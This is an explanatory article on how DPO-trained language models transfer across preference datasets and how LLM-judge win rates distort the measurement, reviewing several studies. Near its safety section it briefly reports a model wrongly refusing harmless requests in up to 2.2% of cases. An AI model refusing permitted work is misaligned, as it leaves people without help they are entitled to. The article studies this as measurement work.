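# How preference-optimised language models transfer across preference datasets, and how LLM-judge bias affects the measurement

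## What are preference datasets, DPO and judged win rates?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers. Developers then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to favour the better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without first building a separate model to score the answers. The method, DPO, became popular with developers of open models, who mostly train on public collections of comparisons made by others. These developers need to know whether the gains hold on prompts and preferences unlike those in the collection. The usual test is to have another language model read two answers and pick the better one.

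A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The dataset card for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) gives an example from a Reddit cooking forum, where someone asked how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to separate the segments of citrus fruit. The other explained that raspberry stains fade within weeks. Reddit's voters favoured the enzyme reply, so it is the chosen answer and the reply about stains is the rejected one. In the form that DPO uses, the label records only which answer was preferred, not how much better it was or in what respect.

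### Who wrote the answers and who labelled them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) created the Reddit TL;DR preference dataset for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by hiring labellers to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Some summaries came from the people who wrote the posts, and the others came from OpenAI's models. All 64,832 comparisons concern one narrow task, condensing a post into fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

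Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") covers open conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that workers on the helpfulness part picked the more helpful and honest reply, while workers on the red-teaming part tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anyone training a harmless model therefore has to reverse the red-teaming choices. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Reddit TL;DR, where researchers trained and monitored their labellers closely.

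Two other datasets use votes from website visitors. In SHP, Reddit users wrote the answers and voted on them. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and treats that comment as the preferred one. It contains 385,000 pairs from 18 forums. The votes are not independent, because Reddit displays the running score and a high score attracts more votes.

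On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted over 240,000 votes (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The training sets made from these votes are much smaller. Ivison, Wang and colleagues removed ties and longer conversations from two public releases, which left 20,465 and 34,269 pairs (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024).

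*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labellers. It gathered 63,967 prompts and collected answers to each from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO needs pairs of answers, so *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Tunstall and colleagues picked at random, rather than always rejecting the worst answer, to add variety and make the training task harder. If the four mean scores are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, the rejected answer is as likely to trail the chosen one by 0.25 points as by 3, and the DPO loss treats the two cases alike.

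None of the four scores measures safety, which may affect the labels. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with reward models, models trained to score answers by how much they would be preferred. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the chosen answer first in 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on safety data. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That is plausible, but 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and many UltraFeedback prompts presumably raise no question of safety, so the safety model's ranking of those answers may carry little information.

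Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) went back to human labels for *HelpSteer*, partly because they did not trust GPT-4's annotations without human checks. An in-house NVIDIA model wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To turn these individual ratings into preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues averaged each answer's scores, leaving out verbosity, and produced 9,270 pairs. A successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), collects direct comparisons from three to five annotators per sample and keeps the three judgements that agree most closely.

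The Tülu 3 mixture, from the Allen Institute for AI, resembles UltraFeedback but is larger. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), its makers started from 271,000 prompts, had GPT-4o score answers from many strong models, and paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. *Tulu 3* (2024) also describes mixing in answers from the model being trained. Researchers call such answers on-policy data, and call answers from other models or from people off-policy.

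### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

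Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward lead of one point gives 73%.

Before DPO, developers fitted a reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. A penalty kept the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a setting called beta ($\beta$) controlled the strength of that penalty. This optimisation problem has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, to express the reward through the model:

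$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains, for a model $\pi_\theta$ in training, is the quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the implicit reward of an answer. With $\hat r_w$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer and $\hat r_l$ for that of the rejected one, the DPO loss of a pair is

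$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs in the dataset. An implicit reward is positive when training has made the answer more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. Because $Z(x)$ has dropped out, comparing implicit rewards makes sense only between answers to the same prompt.

The raspberry pair can serve as a worked example. The log-probabilities are invented, as if taken partway through training, and beta is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code.

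| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (enzyme) | −80 | −76 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Rejected (stains) | −70 | −72 | −2 | −0.2 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.6. The model's implied probability that a labeller prefers the enzyme is $\sigma(0.6) = 0.646$, and the loss is $-\log 0.646 = 0.437$. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

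A training step computes both answers' probabilities under the two models, then the loss, and then changes the trained model's parameters in the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. This change is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which for the raspberry pair is $0.1 \times 0.354 = 0.035$. The weight was 0.05 at the start of training, and it would be 0.088 if the rejected answer's implicit reward were higher than the chosen answer's by 2. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. If the step moves the two log-probabilities to −75.8 and −72.3, the difference in implicit reward grows to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.420. Each step actually averages over a batch of pairs (64 by default in that code), and the other pairs may change the parameters in different directions.

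The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the step had moved the log-probabilities to −76.5 and −73.5, both answers would have become less likely, but the loss would have fallen further, to 0.403. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO lowered token probabilities in general. In the table, the trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability (−72 against −76), although its implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Liu and colleagues compared these two ways of ranking on UltraFeedback pairs held back from training. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward of a model built on Mistral 7B ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly, while its plain probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly.

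Lowering beta lets the model move further from the reference model. With a beta of 0.01, the log ratios in the table would give a loss of 0.664, barely below the starting value, and the model would have to move ten times as far from the reference model to reach 0.437. When Liu and colleagues cut beta from 0.1 to 0.01, the Mistral model's score on a benchmark of win rates against GPT-4 rose from 14.0 to 16.3, then dropped to 12.4 at 0.005. A Tülu 2 model did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. The best beta differed between these two models even though they were trained on the same pairs. It could well differ between datasets too, in which case comparing datasets at a single beta would partly test which one suits that beta.

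The reference model is normally the SFT model. When the answers in a dataset came from an unavailable model, as with HH-RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the chosen answers and used the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the dataset's answers and those the reference model would write.

### How a judge produces a win rate

To compute a win rate, researchers have the tested model answer a set of test prompts and pair each answer with a comparison answer. Rafailov and colleagues used the human-written summary as the comparison on Reddit TL;DR and the dataset's chosen answer on HH-RLHF. Their LLM judge, GPT-4, received the prompt and the two answers, labelled A and B. For dialogue, they asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful. For summaries, they tried two wordings, one asking which summary better covered the most important points and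 the other also asking for concision. GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, only the letter of the answer it chose, which a script could count.

One bias of LLM judges is that the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Rafailov and colleagues therefore randomised the order for every comparison. A stricter method is to judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. The win rate then depends on how flipped verdicts are counted. Suppose that over 200 prompts the tested model wins in both orders on 100, loses in both on 60, and wins in only one order on 40. Counting each flip as half a win gives a win rate of 60%, leaving the flips out gives 62.5%, and counting only the consistent wins out of all 200 prompts gives 50%.

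The comparison answer matters even more. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of 805 questions, originally compared each model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Zephyr, which Tunstall and colleagues trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, won 90.6% of these comparisons, with a standard error of about one point. Liu and colleagues report 13.4% for the same Zephyr model on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 both writes the comparison answers and judges. The second figure is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, but most of the drop surely comes from the stronger comparison answers. A win rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside its prompts, comparison answers and judge.

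### Three meanings of transfer

To study transfer, researchers train a model on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. The transfer gap is the model's score on the source minus its score on the target. Published experiments use "transfer" for three different measurements, and the evidence looks different depending on which one a researcher chose.

One way to measure transfer is to have the model answer the target dataset's prompts and have an LLM judge or a person compare its answers with others. Rafailov and colleagues did this by having models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with human raters. The comparison answers change along with the prompts, so a lower win rate on news could mean that the model writes worse summaries, or that the reference summaries of news articles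 are harder to beat than those Reddit users write for their own posts.

Researchers can also test a model without having it write anything. The model scores both answers in each of the target dataset's pairs, and the researchers count how often the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The test works for reward models and, through their implicit reward, for DPO models. It needs no LLM judge, although the labels may come from one. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels, where it ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly on average. People also often disagree about which answer is better. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the reward model reached 66.7%, while Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers in only about 63% of cases. A model can also rank answers well without writing well. A model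 like the one in the raspberry example ranks the pair correctly but is still more likely to produce the rejected answer.

Transfer can also mean scoring well on general benchmarks that belong to no preference dataset. Ivison and colleagues used eleven of them to compare datasets and found that the gains differed a good deal from one dataset to another. The eleven include multiple-choice knowledge questions, school mathematics, programming tasks with test cases, and checks for toxic output. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise relies on public leaderboards and code tasks. Most of these tests have fixed answers or automatic checks, so a judge's preferences don't affect the score. However, Ivison and colleagues' eleven include both versions of AlpacaEval, so their overall average contains judged win rates. Benchmarks can also overlap with the training data. UltraFeedback's prompts originally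 included questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ivison and colleagues, whose benchmarks included TruthfulQA, trained on a version of UltraFeedback without those questions.

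## Does a model trained on one preference dataset write better answers on another?

Rafailov and colleagues first tested this question in the paper that introduced DPO. They trained GPT-J, an open language model, on Reddit TL;DR with DPO and, separately, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model. PPO adjusts the language model in small steps, using answers that the model writes during training. Both models then summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset with a reference summary for each article. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the references, following the same instructions as for Reddit except that "news article" replaced "forum post".

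GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's news summary to the reference summary in 36% of cases, and the PPO model's in 26%. On Reddit posts, the win rates were about 61% and 57%, so DPO's lead grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. With slightly more random sampling, the news figures were 31% and 23%. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts.

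These figures rank the two methods, but they don't show whether either one made the model better at summarising news. Both models started from the same SFT model, which the news comparison didn't include. If the SFT model would have won 20% of the time on news, DPO's training on Reddit carried over well, but if it would have won 36%, the same as DPO, nothing carried over. The 25-point drop between Reddit and news doesn't show how much carried over either, because the reference summaries changed along with the prompts.

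Two later papers used the same pair of datasets to test new methods against DPO. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), a model trained with DPO on Reddit pairs scored 37.4% on news in an automatic side-by-side comparison. The paper's own method fits a reward model to the Reddit pairs, uses it to rank newly generated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and trains on the resulting pairs. Three variants scored 35.5%, 39.7% and 42.2%. Training on news articles therefore helped in two cases out of three, by 2.3 and 4.8 points, without using any human judgements about news. When a reward model scored the same systems, the gains were larger, at 8 to 10 points.

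The method in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) beat DPO in about 80% of comparisons on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. This comparison doesn't show whether the DPO model had improved on the model it was trained from.

### A comparison of six training methods

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, supplied the missing starting scores. They trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B, and tested them on three pairs of datasets:

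- Reddit TL;DR as the source and CNN/DailyMail as the target.
- SHP's engineering forum as the source and its cooking forum as the target.
- Cybercrime prompts as the source and prompts about violence and physical harm as the target, both from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks which of two answers to a prompt is safer.

The study compared SFT with five preference methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) uses the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty for the rejected answer, and needs no reference model. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are online methods, which learn from answers the model writes during training. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by how far its score exceeds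 the group's average.

The standard set-up ran SFT and then preference training on the source. Other set-ups skipped SFT, or ran it on target data or on a mixture. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with the human-written reference and each forum answer with the forum's chosen answer, with each pair in random order. Beta was 0.1 in every DPO run. Karouzos and colleagues give one figure per configuration, without error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little.

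### Transfer gap and transferred gain

The table shows the win rates that Karouzos and colleagues report for Llama in the standard summarisation set-up. The last two columns show the change from the untuned model's scores.

| Training on Reddit | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Transfer gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | – | – |
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | +14.6 | +20.1 |
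| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | +44.9 | +42.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | +36.1 | +35.1 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | +16.0 | +19.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | −0.7 | +43.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | +17.6 | +42.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods over-specialise in the source dataset. DPO has the highest Reddit score but a transfer gap of 31.8 points, more than eight times GRPO's. In their account, an offline method keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the chosen answers in one fixed set of pairs. An online method trains on answers that change as the model changes, so it is less likely to learn that set's quirks.

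Most of DPO's gap between Reddit and news existed before training, when Llama's gap was 29.0 points. SFT followed by DPO added 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so the gain was almost as large on news as on Reddit. GRPO's gap is small because it scored 27 points lower than DPO on Reddit. On news, DPO, GRPO and PPO finished within two points of one another.

A transfer gap mixes the gap a model started with and the effect of its training:

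$$\text{gap after training} = \text{gap before training} + (\text{gain on source} - \text{gain on target})$$

The gap is 29.0 + (44.9 − 42.1) = 31.8 for DPO and 29.0 + (17.6 − 42.8) = 3.8 for GRPO. A method can therefore have a smaller gap because it learned less from the source. PPO's gap is even negative, because its Reddit score fell 15 points below the SFT model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that drop partly to PPO's unstable training. For a developer who wants good summaries of news, the news column is the relevant one, and DPO and GRPO score practically the same there. DPO is clearly better than GRPO for someone who needs both Reddit and news summaries.

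DPO did not over-specialise here, if that means getting worse at news or ending up worse at it than the other methods. There is more support for the weaker claim that its gains on Reddit only partly carried over to news. Comparing DPO with the untuned model can overstate its contribution, because a model that has never learned to follow instructions may fail to write a recognisable summary at all, and SFT fixes much of that. Measured from the SFT model, DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so about a quarter of the Reddit gain did not carry over.

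Percentage points probably overstate the transfer too, because moving from 60% to 90% is harder than moving from 36% to 58%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a reward lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ over the comparison answer. Adding DPO after SFT increased this lead by 1.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on news, so by this measure half of DPO's gain on Reddit was specific to Reddit. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats all the comparisons behind each win rate as equally hard.

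### The second base model

OLMo's results are less clear. Its untuned version had win rates of 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After SFT and DPO on Reddit, the rates were 40.7% and 41.7%. The gap between the datasets stayed small, but training barely changed the win rate on Reddit, so the model had learned almost nothing there that it could transfer to news.

The same Reddit pairs worked very well when OLMo's SFT data included news summaries. The next table shows how much each model's score changed from just before DPO to after it. Every model in the table used only Reddit pairs for preference training.

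| Model | SFT data | Reddit after DPO | DPO's gain on Reddit | News after DPO | DPO's gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 85.2 | +40.2 | 38.3 | +22.3 |
| Llama | Reddit | 89.9 | +30.3 | 58.1 | +22.0 |
| Llama | Reddit and news | 87.7 | +26.2 | 68.5 | +11.2 |
| Llama | News | 67.8 | +1.6 | 56.8 | +1.9 |
| OLMo | None | 41.1 | −0.7 | 40.1 | +1.0 |
| OLMo | Reddit | 40.7 | −2.4 | 41.7 | +2.7 |
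| OLMo | Reddit and news | 87.8 | +46.3 | 66.9 | +26.5 |
| OLMo | News | 91.0 | +51.4 | 60.4 | +22.2 |

In three of the eight runs, DPO hardly changed either score. The same preference pairs added 51 points on Reddit after SFT on news but nothing after SFT on Reddit, which is hard to explain as a failure to generalise. Training seems more likely to have failed in these three runs, perhaps because one beta and one learning rate did not suit every starting model. In the other five runs, the gain on news was 43% to 73% of the gain on Reddit, and DPO did not lower the news score in any of the eight.

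The OLMo results also weaken the case for GRPO. After SFT on both datasets, OLMo trained with GRPO scored 72.5% on Reddit and 55.9% on news, a gap of 16.6 points. With DPO the gap was larger, at 20.9 points, but both scores were higher, at 87.8% and 66.9%. Across the two base models and three kinds of SFT data, GRPO and DPO each have the higher news score in three of six cases, but DPO leads by 8 to 11 points and GRPO by about 1, 1 and 6. The evidence that GRPO prevents over-specialisation thus comes mainly from Llama.

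Some of the gap also seems to come from the test. Llama models trained only on news still did better on Reddit. After SFT on human-written news summaries, for example, Llama's win rate was 66.2% on Reddit and 54.9% on news. If unfamiliar data explained the whole gap, these models should have done worse on Reddit. The news references are presumably harder to beat when GPT-5-nano is the judge. But the difference was only 1.3 points for OLMo, so no fixed correction would make win rates on the two datasets comparable.

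### Forum answers and safety

Gaps were small for every method on the two SHP forums, and Karouzos and colleagues say that moving from engineering to cooking left helpfulness largely unaffected. They suggest that readers on both forums like clear, direct answers, whereas a news summary has to follow its own conventions.

The scores before and after DPO suggest instead that training on the preference pairs produced no improvement that GPT-5-nano could detect, even on the forum the pairs came from. Llama's win rate on engineering questions was 60.7% after SFT and 60.7% after DPO. On cooking questions, it rose from 60.1% to 61.5%.

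Preference training lowered OLMo's cooking scores. SFT on engineering answers raised its cooking score from 57.3% to 64.4%, but DPO then lowered it to 57.5%, while the engineering score fell by only one point. DPO also lowered the cooking score by 8 to 9 points when the SFT data included cooking answers. The transfer gap stayed below 3 points throughout, so it did not reveal these losses. All five preference methods lowered OLMo's cooking score by at least 5 points after SFT on engineering answers. This is better evidence of harmful specialisation than anything in the summarisation results, although the drops are modest and appeared in only one of the two base models. The cooking scores may also be too high, because a second judge that also checked whether answers explained things as a cook would scored the engineering-trained Llama models 3 to 4 points lower.

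For the safety pair, OpenAI's moderation model scored the answers instead of GPT-5-nano, so the scores are not win rates against a reference. Untuned Llama scored 38.4% on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence. After SFT on the cybercrime data, scores on violence were only 39% to 42%, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence. But scores on cybercrime were sometimes poor as well. GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs reached 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, so the model had learned little refusal that could transfer.

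Where training on cybercrime worked, much of the improvement carried over to violence. DPO applied directly to untuned OLMo raised the cybercrime score from 35.9% to 55.2% and the violence score from 48.2% to 58.1%, about half as many points. KTO raised them to 74.5% and 76.5%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO benefited from treating each answer separately as desirable or undesirable. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are relative, so the safer of two answers may still be unsafe.

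### Other tests with safety and instruction data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found much stronger transfer of safety training. They started from a LLaMA-7B model after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and trained separate copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF preference data. Llama-3.1-70B judged how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table gives these rates at a low sampling temperature, first on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and then on two safety datasets not used in training.

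| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

DPO improved the model more on the new datasets than on the familiar one, partly because the SFT model had much more room for improvement on the new ones. DPO and PPO transferred about equally well, and both did better than KTO and ORPO. This conflicts with the simple view that offline methods over-specialise and online methods generalise. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT component in ORPO's loss explains its weak results. The models did not achieve their safety by refusing everything. The judge found that the DPO model wrongly refused harmless requests in at most 2.2% of cases.

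Differences in the training data probably explain much of the disagreement with Karouzos and colleagues. Janiak and colleagues selected pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, which gives a clearer training signal than a label that only ranks one answer above the other. They also did not limit training to cybercrime, so a "new" dataset could contain many kinds of harm already covered in training. They acknowledge that safety datasets cover so many topics that it is hard to say what lies outside the training data. Their SFT model had also not been trained on dedicated safety data. The results therefore show that safety training carries over from one broad collection to another, but they are weaker evidence about whether it carries over to an unfamiliar type of harm.

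Janiak and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to ordinary instructions were at least as factual as the reference answers. From AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval, this rate fell by 10 to 15 points for DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, by about 14 points for SFT and by 17 to 19 points for PPO. DPO's rate rose slightly on a set of harder, multi-step instructions. They conclude that DPO and KTO are the most robust on factuality, but some of the margins are small, and at low temperature DPO's drop on AlpacaEval was no smaller than SFT's.

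The study also tested the models on Reddit TL;DR, this time as the unfamiliar dataset. Conciseness rates for DPO and KTO were 5 to 13 points higher there than on AlpacaFarm, the source dataset, while those for SFT and PPO were 8 to 13 points lower. Part of the rise for DPO and KTO reflects their low conciseness rates on AlpacaFarm. The difference between the factuality scores on the two datasets is not meaningful, because a classifier that looks for unsupported claims scored the TL;DR summaries, whereas an LLM judge scored the AlpacaFarm answers against references.

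*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compares DPO with SFT on equal amounts of data for models that reason about images and text. The models were trained on tasks that required a specific answer format, then tested on a different format. DPO learned more slowly at first on the familiar format but did better on the new one, and a combination of the DPO and SFT losses did best. DPO's advantage over SFT in generalisation grew during training. The study changed the answer format rather than the preference dataset, but its results also count against the idea that DPO is especially prone to memorising surface features of its training data.

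### What target data adds

A developer can use prompts from the target dataset even without preference labels for them. The option that needed the fewest resources in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments was to add existing news summaries to the SFT stage and keep the preference pairs from Reddit. This raised Llama's final news score from 58.1% to 68.5% and lowered its Reddit score by about two points. OLMo's news score reached 66.9% with the same method.

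The order of training mattered. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after the reverse order. This is strange because the second model had just finished training on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the late switch to news, which they say damaged the summarising skills the model had learned from Reddit. When SFT on news and then Reddit was followed by DPO on Reddit, the win rate on news was 65.6%, compared with 56.8% when DPO came straight after SFT on news.

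Pseudo-labelling produced much higher scores. A stronger teacher model, here Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three answers to each target prompt. Each becomes the chosen answer in a new preference pair, with the original human answer as the rejected one. This assumes that the teacher's answer is better, since nobody compares the two first. Karouzos and colleagues checked the assumption on 200 pairs, and GPT-5-nano picked the teacher's answer in 96.5% of cases for news and 97.5% for cooking.

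Llama won 78.5% of news comparisons after SFT and DPO on pseudo-labelled news, but 83.4% after SFT on the teacher's summaries alone. OLMo won 70.5% after SFT, and DPO added less than two points. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, and very little from DPO. The test also favours this method, because the teacher's style already beat human references almost every time under the same judge.

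Karouzos and colleagues also trained Llama on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts, to separate the effect of the teacher's quality from the effect of the news prompts' relevance.

| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | SFT and DPO: Reddit | SFT and DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original data | 59.6 | 36.1 | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit, teacher's answers | 72.4 | 44.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 |
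| News, teacher's answers | 95.7 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 |

With DPO, training on the teacher's answers for Reddit posts raised the news score by 4.8 points, and using its answers for news articles instead raised the score by another 15.6. Because the teacher was the same and only the domain differed, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the data's relevance to the target domain.

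The Reddit scores cast doubt on that conclusion. SFT on the teacher's news summaries gave 95.7% on Reddit, while SFT on its summaries of Reddit posts gave 72.4%. If relevance were what mattered, the Reddit summaries should have been the better training data. The news set must have had some other advantage that helped on both datasets. The articles are more than twice as long as the posts on average, so the teacher may have written longer or more detailed summaries of them, and GPT-5-nano may score such summaries higher whatever their subject. Comparing the lengths of the two sets of summaries would be a good first check.

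The amount of training data did not explain the advantage. The full news set has 287,000 examples and the Reddit set 92,000, but training on an apparently random tenth of the pseudo-labelled news worked almost as well as training on all of it. DPO's news score fell from 78.5% to 77.1%, and the scores for SFT, KTO and ORPO rose slightly.

Pseudo-labelling also brought large gains on the other two dataset pairs, with one exception. Llama's cooking score rose to about 76%, and its safety scores rose above 95% on violence and 99% on cybercrime with every method except PPO. These models had trained only on violence prompts, so learning to refuse them carried over almost completely to cybercrime once the chosen answers were clear refusals with safe alternatives. The exception was DPO on OLMo. After SFT on the teacher's answers, OLMo scored 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but DPO on the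 same data cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not cause such drops. Karouzos and colleagues think that DPO's contrast between answers can overwrite what the model learned from SFT, which is plausible because the DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

The high scores came with a loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit and 0.07 after DPO on pseudo-labelled news. SFT on the teacher's summaries alone also gave 0.07, so the teacher's summaries caused the drop to 0.07, not DPO. Online training on the pseudo-labelled data preserved more variety, with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. On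 the Reddit pairs, GRPO scored 0.35 and PPO 0.21, compared with 0.24 for DPO. Many of the pseudo-labelled summaries also followed a single template, which the judge did not penalise.

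## Can a DPO model rank answers from a dataset it was not trained on?

A DPO model can both write new answers and rank existing ones. It ranks answers by implicit reward, which is higher for the answer whose probability rose more, or fell less, during training. But it writes using only its probabilities after training, so it can rank a pair correctly and still be unlikely to write the better answer, as in the raspberry example. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on graphs of ten points joined by lines. The chosen answer was a route along the lines that visited every point once and returned to the start, and the rejected answer was a route that did not. The trained model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model could not write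 a single valid route, even for the graphs in its training data.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines how models rank answers by plain probability, which is closer to what they would write. Most preference-trained models, including Zephyr, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but tended to move in opposite directions once a model had moved far from the reference model.

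Ranking matters in practice because some training loops use the DPO model to label its own data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the model answers each prompt several times and scores the answers by implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers for the next round of DPO. The method also adjusts the scores for length and mixes in the original pairs to limit forgetting. Because the model changes each round, it soon has to score answers unlike those in the original dataset, and any ranking errors go into its next training set.

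### Implicit rewards against separate reward models

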